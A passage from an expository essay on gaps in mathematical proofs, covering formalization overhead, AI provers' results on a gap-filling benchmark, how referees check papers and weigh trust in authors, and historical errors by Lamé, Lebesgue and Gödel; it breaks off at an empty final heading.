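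The growth is far worse in predicate logic, which adds "for every" and "there exists". In the late 1970s Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov each constructed a sequence of theorems that have short proofs with lemmas. No *elementary* function bounds the size of their shortest proofs without lemmas, as *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) recounts, so the growth eventually exceeds 2ⁿ, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and every other tower of exponentials of fixed height. The proofs with lemmas in Statman's sequence grow only polynomially, according to *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter* (2016). In 1984 George Boolos gave a concrete example, an inference with a derivation short enough to print in a journal article, but a standard method without lemmas needs more than 10³⁸ symbols to establish it.

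A checker filling a gap can use lemmas, so these results do not put a lower limit on the work. They show how much can depend on thinking of the right lemma. If an author leaves out a lemma that the proof uses repeatedly, a checker who tries to fill the gap without one may be looking for an argument too long for anyone to write.

A lemma used only once does not shorten a proof in this way, because without the lemma its argument would still be written only once. The lemma may still help a reader by dividing one long search into two shorter ones.

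Aryal compared 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, the main Lean library, which human contributors wrote over several years. Intermediate claims made 40% of the AI-written proofs larger than they would have been without them, compared with 13% of mathlib's proofs. Aryal then estimated how much each proof could be shortened by proving repeated pieces once and reusing them. The AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the available saving, and mathlib's proofs achieved 73%. Excluding proofs that call automated tools narrows the difference to 55% against 86%. An AI-written proof can therefore state many intermediate claims and still leave out the lemmas that would shorten it most.

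### Attempts to define "obvious"

A checker could count the obvious inferences needed to fill a gap if "obvious inference" had an exact definition. In 1981 the logician Martin Davis proposed calling an inference obvious if it has a proof that applies each general premise to at most one case. The inference that Socrates is mortal because he is human meets this definition, since its proof applies "all humans are mortal" only to Socrates.

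Davis's definition does not match what people find obvious. Given P(0) and the rule that P(x) implies P(x + 1), the inference to P(1) counts as obvious but the inference to P(2) does not, because its proof uses the rule for both x = 0 and x = 1. Few readers would find the second inference less obvious than the first. The definition also sets no limit on how hard the remaining reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" can be, so it counts as obvious some inferences that would take a person hours to follow.

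Piotr Rudnicki proposed another definition of an obvious inference in 1987, designed for proof-checking programs. It leads directly to an algorithm for deciding whether an inference is obvious. Such an algorithm has to be fast as well as exact, since a proof-checking program runs it at every step.

The proof assistant Mizar has a checker built on a similar idea. TPTP's *Mizar Proof Structure* describes it as deliberately limited and fast, and as an attempt to capture obviousness. The inferences it accepts are meant to be neither too strong for people to understand nor too simple, and users have to break anything more complicated into smaller steps. However, *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* (2014) reports that the checker often rejects inferences that are obvious to the people writing proofs, and sometimes accepts ones that are not. Mizar steps can be counted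 exactly, but the count measures how large a gap is for Mizar, not for a reader.

### How much longer formal proofs are

Another approach is to write the whole proof formally and see how much longer it gets. N. G. de Bruijn, who created the early proof-checking language Automath, estimated that formalizing very careful ordinary mathematics might make it 10 or 20 times longer. He also observed that this factor stayed constant from the beginning of a book to the end.

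In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk measures the *de Bruijn factor* by dividing the size of the formal text by the size of the informal original, after compressing both files so that long names and blank space have little effect. In three examples the factor was 3.7, 3.1 and 4.1. It depends on the detail in the original as well as on the proof assistant. The second example used a more powerful system than the first, but its original was also less detailed, with several statements under the heading "The following facts are easily derived."

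The factors in Wiedijk's later collection of measurements, *The "de Bruijn factor"*, range from 0.44 to 8.8. Most are near four, which Wiedijk attributes to people choosing texts that suit their system. In a 2020 Lean Zulip chat, one user compared a short proof of 1,159 compressed bytes with a Lean version of 5,931, a factor of about five.

A recent formalization came out below one. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026), in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, formalized a one-page proof about families of sets. They still regard 4 as typical and 10 as not unusual. They credit the low value to an existing library that covered the background and to good automation. (The original paper's file also includes a literature review and a bibliography, which have no formal counterpart.)

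This formalization also shows how much work it takes to fill one particular gap. The original paper proves that the sets in a certain family 𝓕, all subsets of a finite group G, contain at least |G|/2 elements on average. It then states, without giving the details, that some element belongs to at least half of the sets. Counting the pairs of an element and a set containing it fills the gap. The number of pairs is the sum of the sizes of the sets, so it is at least |𝓕| × |G|/2. If every element belonged to fewer than half of the sets, there would be fewer pairs than that, which is a contradiction.

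The argument for the omitted step takes a few sentences in English, and a trained reader would probably find it easy. However, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson needed about 53 of their 240 formal lines for it, compared with 100 for the main theorem.

An average also hides large differences between steps. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), about 240 lines of detailed informal mathematics became about 650 lines of Lean. Algebraic arguments usually grew by a small factor, while arguments about eigenvalues that needed new supporting lemmas could grow tenfold; one four-line proof became 40 lines. Geometric arguments can be especially laborious to formalize. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) found that one cannot encode an appeal to spatial intuition, so a short proof that relies on one becomes long and tedious.

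*FormaTheoria* (2026), a project that builds Lean theories from the literature on finite simple groups, reports the largest differences. Two sections of the source text, each one page long, took 5,034 and 103,572 lines of Lean. Page count doesn't measure how much context the author assumed or how much background the formal library lacked.

Another weakness of formal length as a measure of gaps is that the formal proof may take a different route from the informal one. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, consider the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers and their sums. The informal version has about 13,000 words and 17 labelled statements, and the Lean version has at least 910 declarations, the named theorems and definitions in its code. Even if the informal proof's numbered formulas and prose definitions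 are counted along with its labelled statements, the Lean version has about nine declarations for each of these items. But DeDeo and Duede point out that a formal proof can establish the theorem without following the steps of a particular informal proof, so its extra lines may fill gaps in a different argument from the original author's.

### Filling textbook gaps one at a time

The ProofGap collection comes closer to measuring individual gaps. Xie and colleagues drew its 26,116 statements from textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises, an average of 8.66 per exercise. For each statement, a solver has to produce a proof that Lean accepts, and may use the results of earlier steps.

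Every step of a solution counts as a gap here, including many that no reader would question. Xie and colleagues also split some steps. For example, a < b < c becomes three problems (a < b, b < c and a < c), and the third follows at once from the other two.

Together, standard Lean tactics, which are commands that construct parts of a proof automatically, filled 11.20% of the gaps, and the best single tactic filled 9.67%. Xie and colleagues also tested three small language models that specialize in formal proofs, with eight attempts at each gap. They tested larger general-purpose models on a sample of 280 gaps, each from a different exercise. The models also tried to prove the corresponding exercises from the original premises, again with eight attempts at each.

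| Solver | Set of problems | Gaps filled | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Lean tactics together | All | 11.20% | – |
| Kimina-Distill-8B | All | 31.99% | 2.92% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-7B | All | 33.27% | 3.32% |
| Goedel-V2-8B | All | 35.39% | 4.28% |
| GLM-5.2 | Sample of 280 | 65.00% | 3.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Sample of 280 | 87.86% | 13.93% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Sample of 280 | 87.86% | 21.43% |

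The specialized provers were also tested on the sample and filled between 36% and 40% of the gaps, so the general models' higher scores are not just a result of easier problems.

The difference between gaps and whole exercises fits the earlier counting example. Given the intermediate statements, a solver does several short searches instead of one long one. But the comparison also favours the gaps because a solver gets about 69 attempts at an exercise with 8.66 gaps when working on the gaps separately, and only eight when proving the exercise whole.

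Proving an exercise along the textbook's route also means succeeding at every step. If a solver filled each gap independently with probability 0.8786, it would fill all the gaps in an exercise of average length only about a third of the time. This figure is rough because the sample contains equal numbers of gaps from four length groups and success on neighbouring gaps is probably related. Still, much of the fall from 87.86% to 21.43% could come from the number of steps alone. The two best models filled the same share of gaps but differed on whole exercises, so finding and combining the steps must also matter.

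The difference between filling gaps and proving exercises was largest for definite and indefinite integrals, where GPT-5.6-sol filled 90% of the sampled gaps but proved only 2.5% of the exercises. For functions and limits, it filled 95% of the gaps and proved 55% of the exercises.

A solver may also find it easier to write its own proof than to follow the author's. On the exercises that the three specialized provers proved in full, they filled on average only 75% to 79% of the gaps in the textbook's solutions. Finding a different proof of the theorem therefore doesn't tell a checker whether the author's step is sound.

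Both models filled fewer gaps when the reference proofs were long. GPT-5.6-sol filled all the sampled gaps whose reference proofs in Lean had one or two lines, but only 60% of those with 16 lines or more. GLM-5.2 filled 97.1% and 11.4%, respectively. The output limit may explain some of this decline. Each attempt could use at most 8,192 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), and a long formal proof leaves fewer of them for exploring alternatives.

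None of these percentages measures human effort. A model may fail to prove that a denominator is nonzero because it cites a Lean theorem that does not exist, even when a student would see the fact at once. Results also depend on the formal language. Xie and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol as an agent in their own smaller proof language, which has a library of 514 theorems. The agent filled 21% of the gaps that the language's automatic solver had left open. The gaps and procedure also differed from those in the Lean sample, but the change of tools probably accounts for part of the difference in results.

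Every gap in the Lean version also has a verified proof, which Xie and colleagues withheld from the models. So when a solver fails to fill one of these gaps, it has missed an argument that exists. Someone checking an ordinary proof can't be sure that a gap can be filled at all.

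## What referees check and what they let stand

A journal referee who reaches a gap can fill it, ask the author to fill it, or trust the author and read on. Filling every gap would take more time than most referees have. The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, although one said 50 hours was not unusual and another remembered spending about six weeks on nothing but one paper. Greiffenhagen also collected 100 referees' reports on correctness, which show what referees write when they get stuck.

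### How a referee reads a paper

Leading journals often ask a senior mathematician for a quick opinion on whether the result matters and a less prominent one to check the proofs. One editor preferred young referees for checking proofs because older mathematicians tend to skip a paper's proof of a lemma once they see how to prove it themselves. A referee who does this has good evidence that the lemma is true but doesn't know whether the author proved it.

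When Greiffenhagen asked how referees check a proof, many began by saying they do not read it line by line. One described looking for the paper's skeleton, leaving unchecked the steps that seemed plausible enough, and spending the time on steps the referee would not have known how to do. Another said an expert may open a 70-page paper at page 37, because earlier work on the problem has shown where the difficulty must lie. A third admitted to reading the first part of a 34-page paper very carefully and simply believing the second part.

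Referees slow down when a lemma doesn't fit with what other papers have found, when the methods look too weak for the theorem, or when the writing suddenly becomes less detailed. Line Edslev Andersen, whose interviews with seven mathematicians Greiffenhagen summarizes, likewise found that referees compare results with what they already know and usually check in detail only what looks surprising or suspicious. A gap is therefore most likely to pass when the step resembles many the referee has seen before.

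Weber and Mejia-Ramos, in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine tenured mathematicians at a large American research university about reading published work. They draw on these interviews and an earlier study of eight mathematicians to describe three strategies. A reader may trust that other mathematicians have checked the proof, go through it line by line, or group the steps into a few methods and ask whether those methods could prove the result. One of the nine did not always check how each step followed from the last, even as a referee, but looked for the main idea and, if it worked, expected the details to work too.

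Referees have a reason to read for methods as well as steps. Weber and Mejia-Ramos describe a line-by-line reader's confidence in a proof as the product p₁p₂⋯pₙ, where pᵢ is the probability the reader gives to the i-th inference being correct. A reader who is 99% sure of each of 100 inferences should then be only about 37% sure of the proof, if errors in different places are independent. Yet the same reader may be nearly certain of the theorem, because the method is sound and an error in one line could probably be repaired.

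Weber and Mejia-Ramos suggest that this explains how most published theorems can be true even if half of published proofs contain logical errors, as two writers have estimated. The estimate is weak, because one of the two writers, Philip Davis, was repeating what a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had told him, "somewhat in jest".

All of this is self-reported, and mathematicians may not read the way they say they do. In one survey, 92% agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it closely. Inglis and Alcock (2018) tested this in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* by recording experts' eye movements as they read whole research papers, and found no evidence of skimming. The result casts some doubt on stories of going straight to page 37. It doesn't show that the readers checked every line they looked at, since someone can read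 the word "clearly" without looking for the missing argument.

### Using examples to fill a gap

When a step does not follow easily from the text, a careful reader writes out the missing argument. One of the nine mathematicians wrote many such arguments in the margins and, in less familiar fields, also tested the claim on known examples. All nine said examples increased their confidence in a proof, but none claimed to verify a step by examples alone.

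In the earlier study, Weber gave eight mathematicians purported proofs and watched them decide whether each was valid. One was unsure about an assertion, checked a single example, and accepted both the assertion and the whole proof. Others noticed a pattern, or looked for a counterexample and found none. Some worked through an example in a way that would apply to any other case, which comes close to filling the gap, unlike checking that the assertion holds for one number.

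Mathematicians weigh examples with some care. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos describe an experiment in which 97 mathematicians read evidence that a sequence contains no perfect squares. One group saw that the first 12 terms were not squares and learned that a computer had found no squares among the first 10,000. The other group saw that the terms always left remainder 2 or 3 when divided by 4, which squares never do, and learned that this pattern continued for 10,000 terms. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group rated its evidence 16 on average and the second rated its evidence 44. Most large numbers are not squares, so a long run of non-squares is unremarkable, but a regular pattern of remainders suggests a reason why the sequence contains no squares. Twenty-six of the 97 said that a large number of examples had at some time convinced them of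 a claim in their own work.

Examples can still mislead a referee. Consider again the numbers x = a + b√−5, with a and b whole, and suppose that a paper asserts without proof that if an ordinary prime p divides x², then p divides x. A referee who tries p = 3, 7, 11 and 13 will never find a counterexample, because there are none for those primes. To see why, write

x² = (a² − 5b²) + 2ab√−5.

If p divides x², it divides both a² − 5b² and 2ab. Unless p is 2, it must divide a or b. If it divides b, then it divides a² and therefore a. If it divides a, then it divides 5b² and, unless p is 5, also b. Either way, p divides x.

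This argument fails for p = 2 and p = 5, and the assertion is false for both primes. For p = 2 the counterexample is again 1 + √−5. For p = 5 it is √−5, since 5 divides (√−5)² = −5 but not √−5. Anyone who tries to prove the assertion has to deal with the 2 in 2ab and the 5 in 5b², which lead to these exceptions. Testing examples reveals the error only if the referee picks one of these two primes, out of infinitely many, and then a suitable x. A referee would probably try 2 here, but the exceptions to a research lemma may be much harder to construct.

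### Sending a gap back to the author

Greiffenhagen's interviewees rarely found mistakes that ruined a paper. Far more often, a referee could not follow something. Some referees complain in their reports that the authors leave too much work to the reader, without suggesting that the argument is wrong. Others say they tried to work out a step and failed.

A referee in the second position often cannot tell whether the fault lies in the proof. One wrote that a proof had a gap but that they could not tell how serious it was. Another, on seeing the revised paper, could no longer understand the earlier objection and found the disputed cases straightforward. Rejecting that paper after the first report would have been a mistake caused by the referee's own difficulty.

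Referees sometimes ask for less detail. One report in the collection said the authors could shorten their paper without losing rigor, because they had already explained many of the methods elsewhere. Referees want detail where a competent reader needs it, so a referee who asks for more in one place may well ask for less in another.

None of the interviewees suspected authors of using gaps to hide steps they doubted. One said that the mistakes must be somewhere the author cannot see them. Another called a gap the natural form of a mistake, a place where the argument gets from one line to the next by a miracle. A referee's question can draw the author's attention to such a gap.

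Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the best-known case. Nick Katz, one of its referees, had attended a lecture course in which Wiles presented the proof, and had missed a serious flaw in it. He found the flaw only as a referee, when his job was to account for the steps. He emailed Wiles frequent questions about unclear points, and Wiles could answer most of them easily, but one exposed the flaw. Wiles later repaired the proof with Richard Taylor.

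Filling a gap can also create work elsewhere, because the corrected lemma may be weaker than the one that later sections use. Editors lose patience after a few rounds. One told a referee that a paper would be rejected if the referee still couldn't tell after three rounds whether it was right.

Some disputes never end because the author's argument does not convince the referee, but the referee has no counterexample. One interviewee and a colleague spent several weeks on a paper they did not believe and found no mistake. An editor who could not get anyone to comment on a paper learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not found an error either.

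*Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) describes rejection as a mathematics journal's default, so the referee has to give reasons for accepting a paper. An unresolved gap therefore normally counts against the author. Editors do not always follow that rule. In the 1950s the economics journal *Econometrica* received a paper by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proving what became a central theorem of mathematical economics. An associate editor chose the mathematician Cecil Phipps to check the mathematics thoroughly, and Phipps strongly objected to publication. The editors published the paper anyway, relying on another referee's report of a few lines and on comments from the associate editor, who had decided against a thorough check of the mathematics. The theorem was very soon accepted, so overruling a careful referee does not always lead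 to a false acceptance.

### Trusting the author

Most mathematics journals tell referees who wrote the paper. Editors told Greiffenhagen that referees read established authors less closely, and that they scrutinize new PhDs more because they have no track record. A referee may trust an author's work in the author's area of expertise but check it carefully in another area. Some authors have a reputation for sloppiness, and a mathematician giving a quick opinion on a paper may warn the editor about it.

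Mathematicians seem to rely less on an author's name when they referee a paper than when they read published work. Mejia-Ramos and Weber's follow-up survey, *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), asked 118 mathematicians at leading American departments about reading journals. Weber and colleagues report that 83% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to be very confident in a published proof because they trusted its author. Of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 39% agreed with a similar statement about refereeing and 41% disagreed. The respondents were describing their own habits, and referees may not want to admit that they trust a name.

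An author's reputation can lead a reader to skip a gap, but it can also make the reader work harder to fill it. In Weber's study of eight mathematicians, six said that the author's identity would affect how they read a proof. One would assume that a mathematician friend's steps were correct and try hard to justify each one, but would put less effort into making sense of something odd in a student's proof. Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, was so strange that readers might have dismissed it if he had not had a record of strong results.

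A referee who cannot fill a gap can reasonably trust the author if the author's omitted arguments are reliable enough. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a referee would fail to fill 30% of the sound gaps in a paper and 100% of the unsound ones. If 98% of an author's omitted arguments exist and work, failing to fill a gap lowers the chance that this one works to about 94%. If the author's rate is 80%, the chance falls to about 55%. The referee has learned the same thing about the mathematics in both cases, but should be much more worried in the second. Even the 6% risk with the careful author is high if the main theorem depends on the step.

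Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, tested whether knowing who wrote an argument changes how persuasive mathematicians find it. They showed mathematicians short arguments online, told a randomly chosen half who had written each one, and asked everyone to rate its persuasiveness from 0 to 100. The first experiment had 190 mathematicians, the second 71 and the third 214.

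| Argument | Source named to half the readers | Effect of the name on mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Informal reasoning about the digits of π | Timothy Gowers | Higher ratings in all three experiments |
| A picture supporting a fixed point theorem | J. E. Littlewood | Higher ratings in all three, by 17 points in the first |
| A proof by induction about the size of the nth prime | An undergraduate textbook | No significant difference in the two experiments that used it |
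| A proof about a triangle formed from a polynomial's tangents | George Pólya | No difference in the one experiment that used it |

The third experiment changed the question to check that the famous names affected how much readers believed the claim, and not just how they understood the word "persuaded". The effects remained, although the one for the picture was smaller.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that an author's authority matters only if the reader is still uncertain after reading the argument. The proofs by induction and by Pólya left too little uncertainty for the author's name to matter. If this model is right, a famous name should have its largest effect at steps where a referee has tried and failed to fill a gap, because the referee is still uncertain there. The experiments did not test this, because both proofs were short and complete enough for readers to follow. Inglis and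 Mejia-Ramos suggest that a name might affect judgements of a much harder proof.

### Whether mathematicians agree about validity

Mathematicians judge gaps differently, which limits the value of a second referee as a safeguard. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians whether a purported proof from undergraduate calculus was valid and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident in their answers than those who accepted it.

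Inglis and colleagues then showed the people who had accepted the proof a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds. They may have seen the problem already and thought it too small to matter, or they may have been reluctant to reverse themselves. Either way, pointing out a weakness did not settle whether the proof was valid, even though all of them could follow the mathematics.

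A later study found much more agreement. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, had 94 mathematicians judge five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. There was a strong consensus on typical proofs with standard kinds of inference. The 2013 result came from a single argument, so it shows that mathematicians can disagree about an elementary proof but not how often they do.

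Most of the evidence in this field comes from small groups. Dreher and Heinze (2018) criticized earlier studies of how mathematicians accept theorems and proofs for this reason, called them mostly exploratory, and designed an online survey with better instruments. Even a large survey would depend on respondents knowing which evidence convinced them.

### How reliable is refereeing?

The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson complained in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed. In his account, someone reads the introduction, looks at the statements of the results, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems all right. Nathanson often found mistakes in published articles and thought it irrelevant whether he could fix them. He wrote that mathematics contains a web of "semi-proved theorems" that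 rest on sketches and intuitions.

Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 journal editors, of whom 13 replied. Six thought that a referee should check all the proofs in detail, and five thought that checking some was enough, though one of the six was happy in practice to find a referee who checked some. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness, with 61.3% at top journals and 42.5% at middling ones. Since a paper usually has one referee, this implies that nearly half of papers do not get a good check. That is less than Nathanson's "most", but closer to his complaint than to the idea that publication certifies a proof.

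One editor in the survey wrote that almost nothing needs checking when the author is well known, because submitting a correct paper is the author's concern, but insisted on a full check of good results by less familiar authors.

The strongest support for refereeing in the study comes from how often referees agree. Geist and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

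κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

Two referees who agree on 80% of papers, when chance alone would produce 60%, have a kappa of 0.5. Kappa was 0.78 for one mathematical conference and ranged from 0.20 to 0.56 for seven conferences in theoretical computer science, whose papers also consist largely of theorems and proofs. It averaged 0.13 across two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences.

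This comparison is limited evidence about how referees treat gaps. Ordinary mathematics journals seldom have two reports to compare, so the data come from conferences, where referees work quickly and may state that they did not check the details. Their agreement was about whether to accept a paper, which depends on its novelty and interest as well as its proofs. Two referees may also agree because both skipped the same false step. Geist and colleagues call their answer "somewhat ambiguous" because referee agreement suggests greater objectivity than in other fields, but the literature still has serious problems.

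Andersen is more confident, arguing from the interviews with seven mathematicians that one referee is enough to judge validity, even though referees don't read line by line, and that refereeing limits some kinds of intentional gaps in published proofs. Andersen (2021) gives a broader defence in *The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof*. Different experts can check a deductive proof step by step, and the mathematical community accepts it only after several have done so.

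If one referee decides on publication, most of those experts must be people who read the paper later. Greiffenhagen's interviewees agreed that people usually find errors when they use a result or prove it another way, and that authors often find their own. One had withdrawn a paper from a leading journal after reading the page proofs and finding a serious mistake that the referee had missed.

The surveys cast doubt on this defence. Of the 118 mathematicians, 72% said it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof correct because a journal had published it, and 74% said they sometimes read a published proof for understanding without checking it. Referees leave some of the checking to later readers, but those readers also rely on the referee for some of it. Many people can therefore read and use a paper without anyone having filled a particular gap.

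### Which safeguards would catch a false lemma

Suppose a paper about the numbers a + b√−5 has a true main theorem but uses the false assertion from above, that a prime dividing x² must divide x, and introduces it with "clearly". What could stop this error from being published?

A referee who writes out the missing argument would find the exceptions 2 and 5, as the calculation showed. Writing it out is the most reliable safeguard, but the referee has to stop at the step first, and long habit with ordinary whole numbers may prevent that. The usual way of reading makes the referee even less likely to stop if the step is in a preliminary section, far from the paper's main difficulty.

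Comparing the theorem with known results would not help, because the theorem is true. This check is good at finding false conclusions, which show that a proof contains an error somewhere, but it cannot find a bad argument for a correct result. Reading for methods has a similar weakness, since the overall plan may be sound even if one lemma fails.

Asking the author would work if the author tried to prove the assertion before answering. But a referee who only wanted reassurance might be satisfied if the author gave a few examples or cited the rule for whole numbers.

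Later readers with the same training tend to find the same steps obvious, so if the assertion looks right to everyone in the specialty, the tenth reader adds little to the first. If each reader instead had an independent 30% chance of noticing the problem, five would all miss it only about 17% of the time, and ten less than 3%. Use of the result is a better test when it brings in people with different habits, or when someone applies the lemma to p = 2 and gets a contradiction, but this doesn't help with papers that nobody uses.

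Andersen's defence is therefore more convincing for prominent theorems than for the average published proof, and more convincing for theorems than for individual steps. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, offers two terms that help to separate these cases. A proof is *transferable* if a typical expert could become convinced of the theorem using only the proof and what they already know. It is *fixable* if other experts could correct its mistakes. The paper with the false lemma would be fixable if its theorem needed the lemma only for primes other than 2 and 5, or if someone could treat those two primes separately. Mathematicians who tolerate unchecked details may be betting that most errors are fixable. Nathanson complains that a reader who has to make the repair cannot rely on the paper as printed.

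### When a model wrote the proof

All the studies above concern human authors, so we can only infer what they imply for proofs written by AI models. The biggest difference is in trust. Referees trust people with a record in a particular area, but a model has no comparable record until someone has checked many of its proofs in that area, and a new version may behave differently. In the earlier calculation, the referee would not know whether to start from 98% or 80%.

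In 2022 the American Mathematical Society introduced double-anonymous review, in which referees aren't told the author's name, at two of its journals to reduce bias. Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought the practice unworkable in mathematics, mainly because referees can guess the author or find the paper online. One also argued that the process would break down if every paper received the scrutiny given to a new PhD's. A model-written proof always needs that scrutiny, because knowing its author gives the referee little reason to trust it.

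Referees can also infer less from the writing style when a model wrote the paper. A sudden loss of detail in a human paper may show that the author was tired or unsure. Models can produce confident, evenly detailed prose whether or not an argument is sound, so smooth prose is weak evidence of soundness. Referees know from experience where human specialists in their field go wrong, but a model's errors may fall elsewhere, including in the routine passages that a referee would normally skip.

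Greiffenhagen's interviewees held that the author must vouch for a paper because nobody else knows it as well, and they disapproved of authors who used referees to find out whether a result was right. A person who submits a model's proof without working through it cannot vouch for it in this sense, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for the proof. When the referee asks about a step, that person may have to ask the model, which can produce a new argument immediately. That argument may be good, but it is not evidence that anyone had checked the step before the referee asked.

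A model can answer many more questions than a human author would tolerate. Where a referee would have trusted an established colleague with a small gap, they can ask the model for the missing argument, and then for whatever that argument leaves out. This gives the referee more to check, because a competent reader still has to read every answer.

Qualified readers are scarce. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 would take about 5,800 to 7,200 hours to referee at the average of eight to ten hours each, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person. That would be little work if divided among the world's mathematicians, but one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that for some papers perhaps five people in the world can follow all the details, and those five have other papers to read. They often choose partly by the author's name. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson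 has said that a surprising claim deserves more attention when it comes from an esteemed specialist than when it comes from an unknown author, since reading everything would leave no time for anything else.

A referee doesn't need to trust the author when a result has no missing steps to fill in. Mathematicians did not need to trust the model that found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, because they could calculate the determinant and check that two different points have the same image. A long proof with "clearly" at an important step can't be checked this way, and without an author's record to rely on, the referee has less reason to accept that step.

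## Published errors that sat in "obvious" steps

On 1 March 1847 Gabriel Lamé presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to the Paris Academy of Sciences. The proof assumed that factorization was unique in the number systems he was using, and Joseph Liouville, who was in the audience, asked why this should be true. Ernst Kummer had already shown that it is false in some of them, and within three months Liouville had read out a letter from Kummer saying so. The error did little harm because Liouville questioned the step on the first day, but in several other cases nobody questioned the missing step for years.

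### Lebesgue's projections

In *Sur les fonctions représentables analytiquement* (1905), Lebesgue studied the functions that can be built from polynomials by repeatedly taking limits. According to one of his theorems, if F is such a function and the equation F(x, y) = 0 has exactly one solution y for each x, then the implicitly defined function that takes x to y is also of this kind.

The proof uses *Borel sets*, sets built from intervals (or rectangles, in the plane) by repeatedly taking unions and intersections of sequences of sets. The *projection* of a set in the plane onto the x-axis consists of every x such that (x, y) is in the set for some y. Lebesgue claimed that the projection of a Borel set is always a Borel set.

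Lebesgue's argument takes three sentences. The claim is obvious for a rectangle, whose projection is an interval. Every Borel set can be built from rectangles with two operations, which he called I and II′. Operation I takes the union of a sequence of sets, and II′ takes the intersection of a *nested* sequence, in which each set contains all the later ones. He wrote that projection preserves both operations and that the claim therefore holds. He gave no reason why projection preserves them, but he added in a footnote that it does not preserve operation II, the intersection of sets that need not be nested.

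The missing argument for unions is easy, because a shadow of a union is the union of the shadows. For intersections in general, the footnote is right. The single points (0, 0) and (0, 1) have the same shadow but nothing in common. Nesting removes this kind of failure, and for a finite nested sequence it removes the problem entirely, since the intersection is just the last set. But consider the infinite nested sequence

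Eₙ = all points (x, y) with y > n, for n = 1, 2, 3, …

If Eₙ is the set of points (x, y) with y > n, then each Eₙ projects onto the whole x-axis. The intersection of all the Eₙ is empty, because no number y is greater than every n, so its projection is empty too. If x lies in every projection, then for each n there is some y with (x, y) in Eₙ, but Lebesgue needed a single y that works for every n.

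The lemma is true for closed, bounded sets, so testing it on them would not have revealed the error. For such sets one can choose a yₙ for each n, with (x, yₙ) in the nth set, and the bounded sequence of yₙ has a subsequence that approaches some limit y. Since the sets are closed and nested, (x, y) lies in all of them. Lebesgue wrote out a similar argument a few pages later, while proving a related fact about closed sets. On the next page he applied the same conclusion to nested sets that need not be closed, with only the words "under these conditions".

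The sets Eₙ refute the lemma but not the claim about projections, because the whole line and the empty set are both Borel sets. Refuting the claim took a much harder construction by Mikhail Suslin, a 21-year-old student in Moscow. Renfro (2006), in *Mikhail Y. Suslin and Lebesgue's error*, transcribes parts of a biography that describe the discovery. Suslin was reading the paper at the suggestion of his teacher, Nikolai Luzin. In the summer of 1916 he constructed a Borel set whose projection is not a Borel set, and he published the result in January 1917. Luzin wrote that year that French mathematicians had denied the existence of such sets because they followed Lebesgue. (The English translation of Lebesgue's passage that Renfro quotes drops the mark from II′, so Lebesgue appears to rely on operation II in the text and reject it in the footnote.)

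Lebesgue's theorem about implicit functions is nevertheless true, and the lecture notes *We don't know and we will never know* explain how to repair the proof. Luzin and Suslin proved that if a set and its complement are both *analytic*, meaning that each is a projection of a Borel set, then both are Borel. Let f be the implicit function and B a Borel set. The numbers x with f(x) in B form the projection of the part of f's graph where y is in B, and the numbers x with f(x) outside B form the projection of the rest. These two sets are complements because f has exactly one value at each x, so both are Borel, as Lebesgue's theorem requires.

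The repair therefore required a new theorem about a new class of sets. It opened a new field, descriptive set theory, and Lebesgue later called his error a fruitful mistake.

### Gödel's last sentence

In 1933 Kurt Gödel described a method for deciding whether a sentence could be true of some collection of objects. It applied to sentences that begin "there exist …, such that for all x and y there exist …", with no further uses of "for all" or "there exists". In the paper's last sentence, he added that the method would also work for sentences containing the equals sign.

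The omitted argument had to show that equality makes no difference to the method, but equality does affect what such sentences can express. If a sentence without "=" is true of some collection, it stays true when we add an exact twin of any object, related to everything just as the original is. However, "for all x and y, if x and y are both red, then x = y" may become false when a red object gains a twin. An argument that copies objects freely would therefore work for sentences without "=" but fail for sentences with it.

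In the mid-1960s Stål Aanderaa showed that Gödel's proof does not carry over to sentences with equality, although Gödel had remarked that it would work similarly for them. In the early 1980s, about half a century after Gödel's remark, Warren Goldfarb proved that no other method works either. The error did not affect the theorem that Gödel proved in the paper.

### A false theorem without a located error

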